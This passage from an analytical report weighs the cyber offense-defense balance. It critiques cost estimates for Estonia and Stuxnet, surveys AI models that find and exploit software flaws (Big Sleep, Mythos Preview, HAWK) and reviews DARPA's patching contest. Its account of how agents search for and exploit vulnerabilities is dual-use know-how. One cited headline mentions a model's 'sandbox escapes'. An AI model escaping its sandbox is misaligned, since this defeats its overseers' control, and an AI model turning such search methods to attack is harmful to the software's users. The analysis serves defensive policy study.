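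Lieber does not explain why he drops firepower, but the reason is fairly clear. The firepower criterion depends on soldiers crossing open ground while the defender shoots at them from cover. The people who attacked Estonia's computers did not have to cross any ground. They could work from home, many of the machines they used belonged to strangers, and no Estonian countermeasure could injure them. A firewall can block an intrusion, but the intruder can usually try again a moment later, having lost almost nothing.

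Malone emphasizes that an attacker can reuse a program that fails. The legal risk is also low. In 2010 a US reporting center received more than 303,000 complaints of internet crime and referred about 121,000 of them to law enforcement. The referrals that FBI analysts prepared led to 31 arrests and six convictions. If we count arrests as the attackers' casualties, defenders had very little firepower.

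This describes floods of traffic well, but zero-days less well. Huntley and Shives use perishability to mean a computer weapon's tendency to stop working after one use, because the victim finds and removes the vulnerability. They use obsolescence to mean that a routine update happened to remove the vulnerability before anyone used the weapon. Stuxnet used up several zero-days, which were probably the closest thing to losses that its makers suffered.

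Read literally, the firepower criterion would absurdly class Stuxnet as an innovation that helps defenders, because the worm added destructive power by breaking machinery. One could avoid this result by redefining firepower as whatever raises the attacker's expected loss per attempt. Better detection would then count as firepower, although it destroys nothing.

The absence of ground also makes offense harder to define. Jervis defined an offensive advantage partly by the ease of taking territory. Huntley and Shives, in *Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance* (2025), doubt that this carries over to a largely virtual domain, where taking or holding something looks less like charging a hill than like winning over a population. One rough equivalent is a botnet, whose controller in a sense holds other people's machines until the owners clean them. But the attackers in the Estonian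 case did not need to hold any Estonian machine to achieve their goal of stopping other people from using the websites.

The idea of a cyber offense still holds despite this objection, because Lieber's definition of offense includes destroying assets as well as seizing territory, and Stuxnet easily meets it. The objection is a more serious problem for the firepower criterion, and it also suggests caution about counting break-ins. Armies have often crossed a border and lost the war, and Huntley and Shives point out that a penetrable border is not, by itself, evidence that offense has the advantage.

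Gipper (2020), in *The Cyber Offense-Defense Balance Revisited*, uses a different set of six variables, including exposure, insulation and resilience, and finds that actors perceive offense as dominant. This finding concerns the actors' beliefs, which may be wrong.

### Malone's cost model

Without firepower, the case for offense rests heavily on cost. Lieber reports an estimate that the cost ratio in cyberspace favors attackers by 132 to 1. The number comes from Malone's thesis, which Lieber cites in an endnote. Malone calculates a ratio of 131.7, which he gives as 131 in his abstract and 132 in his conclusion. But the thesis contains several other ratios, and they differ enormously.

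Malone states his ratios as defender dollars per attacker dollar, so a larger number means attacking is cheaper relative to defending. This reverses the convention in which a balance of 3 to 1 meant the attacker had to spend three times as much as the defender.

| What Malone compares | Attackers' cost | Defenders' cost | Defender dollars per attacker dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap attacker and one cheap defender | $27,070 | $35,625 | 1.32 |
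| One attacking team and one large defender | $519,008 | $1,358,926 | 2.62 |
| One cheap attacker and one large defender | $27,070 | $1,358,926 | 50.2 |
| All attackers and all US firms | $11 billion | $1.8 trillion | 131.7 |
| Estonia, 2007 | $72,000 | $30.5 million | 424 |
| Stuxnet | $4.7 million | $34.3 million | 7.3 |

Malone adds up the costs of wages, hardware and software for one attacker and one defender, using salary surveys and online prices from late 2012. His cheap defender pays for a third of a network specialist's time, about $5,700 of hardware and $140 of software. His cheap attacker pays for a quarter of a security specialist's time and spends $383 on a computer, botnet software and a service that hides the attacker's address.

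Wages make up almost 99 percent of the attacker's cost, so the result depends on how long the attacker works. Malone assumes a quarter of a year's pay, but he found no reliable study of how long an attack takes. If the attacker worked a third of the year, as the defender does, the attack would cost $35,966, slightly more than the defense, and the defender would have the advantage. Malone also leaves out the price of zero-days, which *Forbes* put at $5,000 to $250,000 each, reasoning that most attackers do not use them.

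**All attackers and all firms.** Malone multiplies Symantec's figure of 82 targeted attacks on companies a day by the 5.7 million firms in the United States to get 470 million attacks a day. He times a common scanning program and calculates that one person could probe about 3,700 addresses in an eight-hour day or 11,000 around the clock. At those rates, 470 million attacks would require between 43,000 and 128,000 attackers. He uses the midpoint of about 86,000, which gives 67 firms for every attacker. Multiplying the ratios of 1.32 and 2.62 by 67 gives about 88 and 175, which average 131.7.

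Several of these steps are doubtful. Symantec's 82 attacks a day look like a total for all companies, but Malone's multiplication treats them as attacks on each company. If 82 is the total, a single attacker could scan that many addresses in about 11 minutes, and the ratio would run into the millions. Malone also averages two ratios instead of comparing totals. His own totals, $1.8 trillion for defense and $11 billion for offense, give a ratio of 161. He concedes that the defensive figure seems high. It is about 20 times the $86 billion in security spending for 2016 that he cites from a forecast by the research firm Gartner.

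Lieber also counts much the same advantage twice when he presents mobility and cost as separate grounds for thinking that offense has the advantage. Most of the 132 comes from the 67, which is the number of targets one attacker can reach, and that is close to what mobility means on a computer network.

Malone estimates the cost of the attacks on Estonia from what it would have cost to rent the botnets. He assigns $500 to each of the 12 largest attacks, $250 to each of 22 medium ones and $125 to each of 52 small ones, for a total of $18,000. Because Arbor Networks had tracked only part of the campaign, he multiplies this by four to cover the month, which gives $72,000. To estimate defensive spending, he assumes that Estonia's government spent the same shares of its budget on computing and security as the US government did in 2011, then adds estimates for three news organizations and two banks.

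Malone's ratio of 424 for Estonia compares a year of defensive spending with a month of attack spending. If he had counted only a month of defensive spending, it would have been about 35. He also leaves out the attackers' wages, which make up most of the cost in his model of a single attacker. This raises the ratio, while his omission of the telephone companies' and political parties' defensive budgets lowers it. Huntley and Shives give one of Malone's two case-study ratios as 4.3, apparently a mistake for Estonia's 424.

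Malone's ratios all divide what one side spent by what the other side spent, whereas Jervis asked how much a defender must add to offset another dollar of offense. Malone's method can mislead. If Estonia had spent nothing on security, the attacks would have been even easier, but the ratio would have fallen to zero, implying an overwhelming advantage for defense. If the government had wasted another $30 million on useless software, the ratio would have doubled in the attackers' favor. To his credit, Malone published his assumptions in enough detail for others to check, and he describes the data as very rough. But his figures cannot support a general claim that attack is 132 times cheaper than defense.

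### Why Slayton reaches the opposite result for Stuxnet

Malone finds that Iran spent about seven dollars on defense for each dollar that the attackers spent on Stuxnet. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) concludes that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. She also concludes that it achieved little, since it set back the nuclear program by less than three months.

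The two analysts agree that skilled labor matters more than equipment, but they count different labor. For the attackers, Malone counts ten computer specialists working for four years on ordinary US government salaries. He adds one $20,000 centrifuge, a share of office computing costs, and 25 percent for secrecy. He mentions extensive reconnaissance but does not list its cost separately.

Slayton considers intelligence gathering the main expense. To sabotage a centrifuge without being noticed, an attacker has to know how engineers run the plant, including the methods and settings they use to control pressure. Engineers pass much of this knowledge to one another without writing it down, so nobody can steal it from a computer. Collecting it requires human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks.

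A moderate intelligence budget could reverse Malone's result. His figures for attack and defense differ by $29.6 million over four years, or $7.4 million a year, enough to employ about 84 people at the average salary he uses. Two governments could easily have had that many spies, analysts and engineers working on Iran's enrichment program, although the real number is secret.

Malone's figure for Iran is just as sensitive to his assumptions. He had no Iranian security budget, so he estimated the country's total nuclear spending in three ways, got results from $224 million to $826 million, and took the average, $440 million. He then multiplied that by 7.8 percent, the share of its budget that the US nuclear weapons agency spends on security, to get $34.3 million.

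That share covers guards and fences as well as computers. Malone includes all of it because physical defenses mattered in this case, which is reasonable for an isolated plant. But the US agency spent only about a quarter of one percent of its budget on information security. Applied to Iran, that smaller share gives $1.1 million a year, less than a quarter of the $4.7 million Malone thinks the attackers spent. Over the same four years it gives $4.5 million, almost as much as the attackers spent. If one counts all of Iran's nuclear security for four years, Iran spent 29 times as much as the attackers. Malone's data can therefore show a large advantage for either side, or none, depending on which spending and how many years are counted.

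Slayton seems closer to the truth about Stuxnet, because Malone omits what was probably the largest expense. Her conclusion does not extend to Estonia, and she does not claim it does. She says breaking into information systems is easy and fairly cheap, while causing a precise physical effect is hard. *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* cites the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, who draw a related distinction between cyber strategies of espionage, disruption and degradation. Estonia looks like disruption and Stuxnet like degradation, and there is no reason to expect the same cost ratio for both.

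Slayton also redefines the balance as a comparison between the two sides' net gains, meaning the value of each side's operation minus its cost. Suppose sabotaging a program is worth $5 billion to an attacker and costs $300 million, while protecting it is worth $5 billion to the defender and costs $100 million. Attack costs three times as much as defense, but success would leave the attacker $4.7 billion ahead and the defender $4.9 billion ahead, so both have a strong reason to proceed. Slayton thinks Stuxnet was like this, because the value each side placed on Iran's nuclear program greatly exceeded that side's costs.

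Her definition explains why a government might pay for an expensive attack. It is less useful for classifying technology, because the value of an operation depends on politics. If the two governments became friendlier, the attacker's expected gain would shrink and the balance would move toward defense, even though the technology had not changed. Testing a technology therefore requires holding the values constant and asking how the technology changes the costs. Slayton would probably disagree, because *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the longer article behind the policy brief, also treats organizational skill as a large part of the balance.

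Her argument on that point is strong. She grants that complexity helps attackers in principle, because if vulnerabilities are numerous and both sides search at random, the defender is unlikely to find and patch every one before the attacker finds one to use. But defenders have full access to their own systems, can check software for common errors before release, and can scan continually for new problems. She attributes most successful attacks to poor management by defenders and to attackers' simpler goals. If she is right, much of what Malone measured was defenders' incompetence, which Lieber's version of the theory is supposed to exclude.

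### Uncertainty and secrecy

Lieber accepts that offense is easier than defense in cyberspace but doubts that this will lead to more wars. He thinks computer attacks are too uncertain for leaders to expect the quick victory that would tempt them to start a war. An attacker cannot be sure how its program will spread, what defenses it will meet, or how fast the victim will recover. Probing a network in advance may only show the defender what needs fixing. An attack on communications or supply systems also kills nobody directly, so a physical attack would probably have to follow it. Russia's computer attacks on Georgia in 2008 supported a conventional invasion.

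Lieber applies this to the fear of a "cyber Pearl Harbor." In 1941, he argues, Japan's leaders were fairly confident that they could damage the American fleet, but they could not predict whether Americans would support a long war. A government that opened a war with a computer attack would have to guess both the damage and the political response.

The argument is convincing for wars but weaker for sabotage. Stuxnet's makers faced all the uncertainties on Lieber's list and went ahead anyway. They were not counting on the program to win a war, and they had reason to hope that Iran would never learn who was responsible. Uncertainty discourages a government from staking its survival on an attack, but it matters much less when the government would lose only a few years of work if the attack failed.

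The effect of secrecy is more disputed. Lieber thinks an arms race is unlikely in cyberspace because a state can rarely detect another's preparations unless attacks are already under way. Huntley and Shives argue that this secrecy encourages an arms race, because even a peaceful state cannot confirm that its rivals are holding back and so has reason to acquire weapons in case they are not. The risk that any one weapon will stop working also encourages states to stockpile many, which leads to what Huntley and Shives call a "silent arms race."

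Huntley and Shives have the better argument about stockpiling. A government that has read about Stuxnet knows what is possible and can worry about a rival's preparations without seeing them. But they do not show that stockpiles lead to war, and they find mixed effects on crises. A state may save a weapon that works only once until it matters most, which has a calming effect. It may also hurry to use the weapon before a software update makes it worthless.

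Secrecy would matter less if observers could tell defensive programs from offensive ones when they saw them. Malone thinks they can, because a program's code determines what it does, and code written for an attack cannot protect anything. Slayton's account is more persuasive. Defenders routinely attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and they break into foreign networks to learn what might be coming. To the victim, an intrusion meant to give warning looks the same as one that prepares an attack, because the difference is in the intruder's purpose, which the code does not reveal.

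### Terrain that people can redesign

Huntley and Shives think defense has an advantage in computer networks that it lacks on land or at sea, because the owners of a network can rebuild it, while no defender can move a mountain range into an invader's path. Their examples include the replacement of the internet's addressing system and a possible redesign of computers to store data and instructions in physically separate memory, which would make some kinds of malicious software useless. An attacker's program has to fit the system it was written for, so if the owner changes the system, the attacker may have to start again.

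This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Millions of people and companies shape cyberspace without coordinating, and few of them put security first. A redesign can take decades to spread, and the new software has vulnerabilities of its own. Attackers can also study a new design as soon as they get a copy.

In their 2025 paper, Huntley and Shives see some merit in the conventional view that cyberspace favors offense. They attribute much of this advantage to the characteristics of cyberspace rather than to the weapons states use there. Those characteristics can change much faster than rivers or mountains, so any estimate of the offense-defense balance needs a date. Malone's prices, for example, are for firewalls and antivirus programs on sale in November 2012.

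## AI that finds software flaws

Slayton granted that complexity helps attackers in principle when both sides search for vulnerabilities at random. When she wrote in 2017, searching was slow because finding the subtler vulnerabilities usually required a skilled person to read the code. AI models can now do much of that reading, and attackers and defenders can both use them to run the same search. The first publicly known case of a model finding a vulnerability in widely used software dates from 2024, and by the spring of 2026 a single model had found thousands of serious ones.

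### How the search works

Before AI models, the main automatic method of finding flaws was fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of random inputs and records which of them cause a crash. Fuzzing is cheap to run, but it reaches some parts of a program much more easily than others. People found many of the remaining flaws by reading the source code and working out what could go wrong.

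An AI agent, a model that can run other software and act on the results, can both read code and test it. Google's security research team, Project Zero, built an early example called Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. Project Zero gave the agent a recent change to SQLite, a widely used database program, and told it to look for related mistakes elsewhere in the code (Google Project Zero, 2024). The team chose this narrow task because attackers often exploit flaws similar to ones that developers have already fixed. The agent read the code, proposed a possible error, wrote a test and ran it. The first test failed because the team's copy of SQLite lacked a component. The agent rewrote the test to use a different component, crashed the program and wrote a report on the cause. The flaw it found was slightly different from the one it had started looking for.

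Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a broader search with a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a test environment with no internet connection.
2. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to check its suspicions, and reports either no flaw or a flaw with an input that demonstrates it.
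4. A final copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important. Security professionals then check the most serious ones before anyone contacts the program's maintainers.

The instruction to each copy is about a paragraph long and essentially asks it to find a vulnerability, which a criminal could also write.

The tests matter because models also report flaws that don't exist. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. A standard tool detects these errors as they happen, which leaves little doubt about whether a report is correct. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, produced 112 reports about the Firefox browser, and all of them described real flaws. Other flaws, such as a mistake in the rules about who may open a file, are harder to confirm because they don't cause a crash.

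### The record from 2024 to 2026

Big Sleep found the SQLite vulnerability in early October 2024. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release, so it never put users at risk. Google Project Zero then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as the agent.

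In July 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite vulnerability, one that attackers already knew about. According to Google's *A summer of security*, the company's threat intelligence staff supplied information that pointed to the danger, and Google blocked the attack before it happened.

The number of software flaws found by AI grew quickly in 2026. In February, TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Carlini and colleagues ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen flaws for a total of under $20,000. The worst flaw was 27 years old and would have let an outsider crash the machine over a network. The run that found it cost less than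 $50, but the total is a fairer measure of the cost because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

That is less than $1,000 per flaw. Malone's thesis cited prices of $5,000 to $250,000 for a single zero-day in 2012. The comparison overstates the model's cost advantage, since few of the OpenBSD flaws would have been worth that much to an attacker. The same is true of FFmpeg, which most large video services rely on. Several hundred runs on it cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old vulnerability that years of fuzzing had missed, but Carlini and colleagues thought the vulnerability would be hard to use in an attack.

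Firefox provides the clearest comparison between models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 fixed 271 found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports a similar jump for Chrome, whose developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. Searches with Google's Gemini models had earlier found one more than 13 years old. Outsiders were searching too, and by March 2026 Chrome's security team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025.

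Anthropic gave about 50 partner organizations early access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing program. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by May 22. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

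The reports can be real but of little use to the people who receive them. By November, the maintainers of curl, a common program for transferring data, had assessed 25 published reports from a later Anthropic scanning service. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed the other six as low-severity vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

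Public disclosures also rose. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organizations disclosed roughly three and a half times as many serious vulnerabilities in June 2026 as in any month before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI (2026), which publishes the data, has since revised the earlier monthly record from about 440 to about 490, so the multiple may be somewhat lower. It also notes that part of the increase may come from more people looking. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic's next version was even better at finding vulnerabilities.

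Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. In May, Anthropic estimated that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities it had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found this odd and complained that the company was withholding details that might explain it. Anthropic's explanation was that many of its reports were recent, that it was probably missing some patches, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down.

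By November 2, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger and only 217 fixes. The implied repair rate of about half a percent is misleading. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard counts every crash or suspected vulnerability as a candidate before anyone has checked it, and the 37,966 findings seem to be mostly unchecked candidates. The ledger also omits many fixes, since Firefox alone had 271. The trend is harder to explain away, because the ledger gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2.

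### Attack or repair

It is fairly clear that an attacker who needs little more than a way into a system can now get one much sooner. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned the flaws it found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

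AI that finds software flaws speeds up some attacks more than others. Finding Windows vulnerabilities faster would have done little to shorten the years that Stuxnet's makers spent learning how the Natanz plant worked. AI search meets the mobility criterion for breaking into a system, which may be most of the work in a data theft but was a small part of the Stuxnet operation.

For software, the nearest thing to firepower is whatever raises an attacker's expected loss per attempt. Finding and recording a vulnerability has this effect only if somebody then repairs it. Mozilla says it used to aim to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and so valuable that even those attackers would hesitate to use one up. Each repair serves that aim. The attackers who lost their SQLite vulnerability in 2025, for example, also lost whatever they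 had spent on finding or buying it.

The same finding can therefore meet either criterion, because a maintainer can use it to write a patch and a criminal can use it to build an exploit. Companies can't easily train a model to be good only at defense. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit vulnerabilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train it for this. The same improvements made the model better at writing patches.

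Defenders can search a program for flaws before anyone else has a copy, an advantage that armies lack. Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw this way. For software already in use, whether AI favors attackers or defenders depends on how thoroughly each side searches.

### Why more searching may help attackers first

A fixed cost ratio, such as 3 to 1, implies that the balance stays the same when both sides spend more. If $3 million of attacking forces offsets $1 million of defense, $6 million should offset $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio often changes with the amount spent. A wall along half of a border is nearly useless if the invader can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes it far more than twice as useful. In the First World War, the armies in France covered the whole front, which similarly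 kept attackers from going around them.

They apply this idea to software by counting the zero-days an attacker can expect to have. Suppose a program contains N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The two searches are independent, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of all the vulnerabilities, and so, on average, the same fraction of those the attacker found. The attacker can expect to have this many zero-days:

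A × (N − D) / N

If software has 100 vulnerabilities and an attacker and a defender search for them with equal effort, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days when each side has found 10 vulnerabilities. That number rises to 25 when each has found 50, then falls to 9 at 90 and zero at 100. More searching therefore helps the attacker until each side has found half of the vulnerabilities, and helps the defender after that. Early on, the two sides have rarely found the same vulnerabilities, so nearly everything the attacker finds is unknown to the defender, but later the defender has already patched most of what the attacker finds.

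Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It also appears in the effort an attack requires. The attacker must find two vulnerabilities to expect one zero-day if the defender has found 50, ten if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99. Malone's ratio, defender effort per unit of attacker effort, would therefore fall from 25 to 9 to about 1. His single figure of 132 could be right for at most one level of effort.

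The model conflicts with an argument that the security researcher Eric Rescorla made in 2005. He claimed that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, which would mean that defenders accomplish little by searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds when both sides find only a small share of the flaws. But when the defender finds most of them, it will usually have already repaired a flaw that an attacker finds, even if both search at random.

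In an article for a wider readership, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) added that changes in quantity are easier to forecast than new kinds of weapon. Nobody knows how to use a new weapon until armies have tried it, whereas a tool that finds more vulnerabilities extends what both sides already do. They gave automated vulnerability discovery as an example where attackers could gain first and defenders later.

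Their argument is a serious problem for the mobility and firepower criteria, which classify a technology by what it does. If the effect reverses as both sides use more of the same tool, no fixed property of the tool can determine who benefits. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives a different reason to doubt that a verdict for either side is worth much, which is that the practical goal is to move the balance toward defense wherever it now stands. That is reasonable policy advice, but a government deciding how urgently to act would still want to know whether, at current levels of use, more use of the tool helps attackers or defenders.

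### A model with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure how many zero-days the attacker can expect to have, but many attackers need only one. The following model, which is original to this report, shows how much this changes the result.

A program has 100 flaws. Each side finds each flaw independently with probability p, the defender repairs whatever it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. For a single flaw, the chance of this is p(1 − p). The chance that it happens for at least one of the 100 is:

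1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100

| Chance that a side finds any given flaw (p) | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 10% |

The attacker does equally badly at both ends of the table, because it finds very few flaws when p is low and the defender finds nearly all of them when p is high. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of zero-days falls by almost two thirds, but the attacker is still practically certain to have at least one. Its chance doesn't drop below half until each side finds about 99.3 percent of the flaws. A government that wants a large stockpile therefore starts to lose out once p passes 0.5, while a criminal who needs only one zero-day will probably have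 it until the defender finds almost every flaw.

Mozilla thinks defenders can find all the flaws in Firefox. It argues that the flaws are finite and should be understandable, because people designed the browser in modules they could understand. In its view, attackers did well in the past because machines missed many flaws that skilled humans could find. An attacker could spend months looking for one of those flaws, while the defender had to worry about them all. Mythos Preview closes that gap between machines and skilled humans, since Mozilla has found no category of flaw that humans can find and the model can't.

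The Firefox numbers suggest that software was recently far from the safe end of the curve. Mozilla fixed 293 flaws found by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 found 22 of them, or about 8 percent. This overstates the difference between the models if the first search was less thorough, and some of the later flaws may have been in new code. Still, a defender who stopped after the first search would have left hundreds of flaws for an attacker with a better model to find. If Firefox were nearly free of flaws, each new model should find fewer than the last. A long decline in the number found, despite better models, would be good evidence for Mozilla's optimism.

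### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is slow repair, since it assumes that a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it. If each side finds 99.9 percent of the flaws but the defender repairs only 99 of every 100 it finds, the attacker's chance of having at least one rises from 10 percent to 67 percent. If the defender repaired only 14 percent, the share of the serious vulnerabilities Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched by May, the attacker would be practically certain to have at least one. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, provided that they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

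*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security (2026)* treats discovery and repair separately. The defender first decides how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. They race to find a vulnerability, and if the attacker wins, the defender has to repair the damage, at a speed that depends on a separate investment. In a race of this form, if the attacker would take three months on average to find a given flaw and the defender would take one, the attacker finds it first a quarter of the time. If AI doubles both speeds, that share doesn't change, but the wins come sooner, and each is worth as much to the attacker as before unless repair also speeds up.

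The assumption that attacker and defender find flaws independently is also doubtful when they use similar models. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might find the same vulnerabilities more often than people do, and showed that this would help the defender. In the 100-flaw model with p at 0.01, if the defender has already found 90 percent of the flaws the attacker finds, the attacker's chance of finding one the defender missed falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, although neither side has found more flaws than before.

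There is some evidence that separate searches find the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of Mythos Preview a different file partly so that the copies wouldn't all report the same bug. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in early November. It interprets this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. That is plausible, though Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so the duplicates may have built up over a longer period. However, Google scans Chrome's code repeatedly because separate runs of a model can find different things. An attacker's findings would overlap less with a defender's if the attacker used a different or better model.

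Developers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws. Suppose an attacker and a defender have each found 99.9 percent of the old flaws, and an update adds five new ones. If each side independently has a 50 percent chance of finding each new flaw, the attacker has a 76 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender misses. Defenders can avoid much of this risk by searching for flaws before release. Google now scans every change to Chrome within a day, and in May 2026 it stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Mozilla worries that AI-written code may grow too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs could then multiply faster than anyone finds them.

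The model is too pessimistic because it ignores that attackers often need more than one flaw. Firefox isolates each website in a separate process, so an attacker has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the barrier around that process. If 50 of the 100 flaws are of each kind, needing one of each lowers the attacker's chance at p = 0.01 from 63 percent to 15 percent. The requirement gives little protection at middle values of p, where the attacker almost certainly has both.

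The model also assumes that both sides are equally capable, following the rule that differences in skill should be analyzed separately. Many organizations will be less capable than their attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)* applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. If both sides start at p = 0.001 and only the attacker improves, to 0.01, its chance rises from 10 percent to 63 percent. Giving defenders early access, as in Project Glasswing, is an attempt to put them ahead instead.

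### HAWK

AI can also search for flaws in the mathematics on which software depends. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), they included researchers at the university and at the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition to choose new signature standards and had survived two years of expert review.

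Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The one Anthropic researcher who supervised it was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. The attack effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but restoring their intended security would have required doubling the key size, which removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

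Anthropic published a second result on the same day, a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of the encryption standard AES. Neither this attack nor the one on HAWK threatened any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results (2026)*, a post on a cryptography blog, describes the two results as very different in quality. The HAWK attack was also easier to check because it comes with code that anyone can run, whereas two Anthropic researchers needed almost a month to become confident in the AES attack, which the model had found in a week.

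Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published the result on July 28, when the news also went to the competition's public mailing list.

This capability was offensive by the question about time, since it made forging signatures far quicker than anyone had thought possible. Its result was defensive because the competition exists to find such attacks before anyone depends on a scheme. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no patch was needed. Researchers had earlier broken SIKE, another candidate in the government's search for quantum-resistant methods, in an hour on a laptop.

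If the government had adopted HAWK and the same attack had been published ten years later, device makers would have had to replace keys and software wherever they used HAWK, while anyone could read how the attack worked. An attacker who found it and kept it secret could have had an even greater advantage. The $100,000 search cost very little compared with such a replacement, and a standards body could afford several like it before choosing a scheme.

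## AI that writes patches

AI models now find software flaws faster than human maintainers can repair them, so the obvious next step is to have models write the repairs too. The largest public test of whether they can was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that the Pentagon agency DARPA ended in August 2025.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Forty-two teams entered the competition, and the seven finalists' systems had to run for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the setup in *SoK*. Each team got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The organizers built 48 scored challenges from 24 real open-source programs and placed 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the repairs could not have been in any model's training data.

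A system could score in four ways:

- up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, which proved that the flaw was real
- up to 6 points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working
- up to 1 point for judging whether another tool's warning about a flaw was correct
- up to 7 points for correctly linking these results to one another, with a penalty of up to 7 for a wrong link

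Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and a team that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its total. The organizers tested each patch against all the inputs that any team had found to trigger the flaw, so a patch that blocked only one route to the flaw could easily fail.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (corrected from 70) and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. It says the systems patched 68 percent of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 flaws and 80 percent of the 54 they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. The totals count a flaw as patched if any of the seven systems patched it, so they probably overstate what one system could do.

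The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task was any success in one of the four scoring categories, not just a patch, and the teams spent about $359,000 in all. That implies some 2,360 successes. Seven perfect systems would have had only about 1,400 successes on the planted flaws, so DARPA may have counted repeated submissions. One team's system submitted more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. Dividing the total spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw, but that is too high for a single system because seven teams were paying to find and repair the same flaws.

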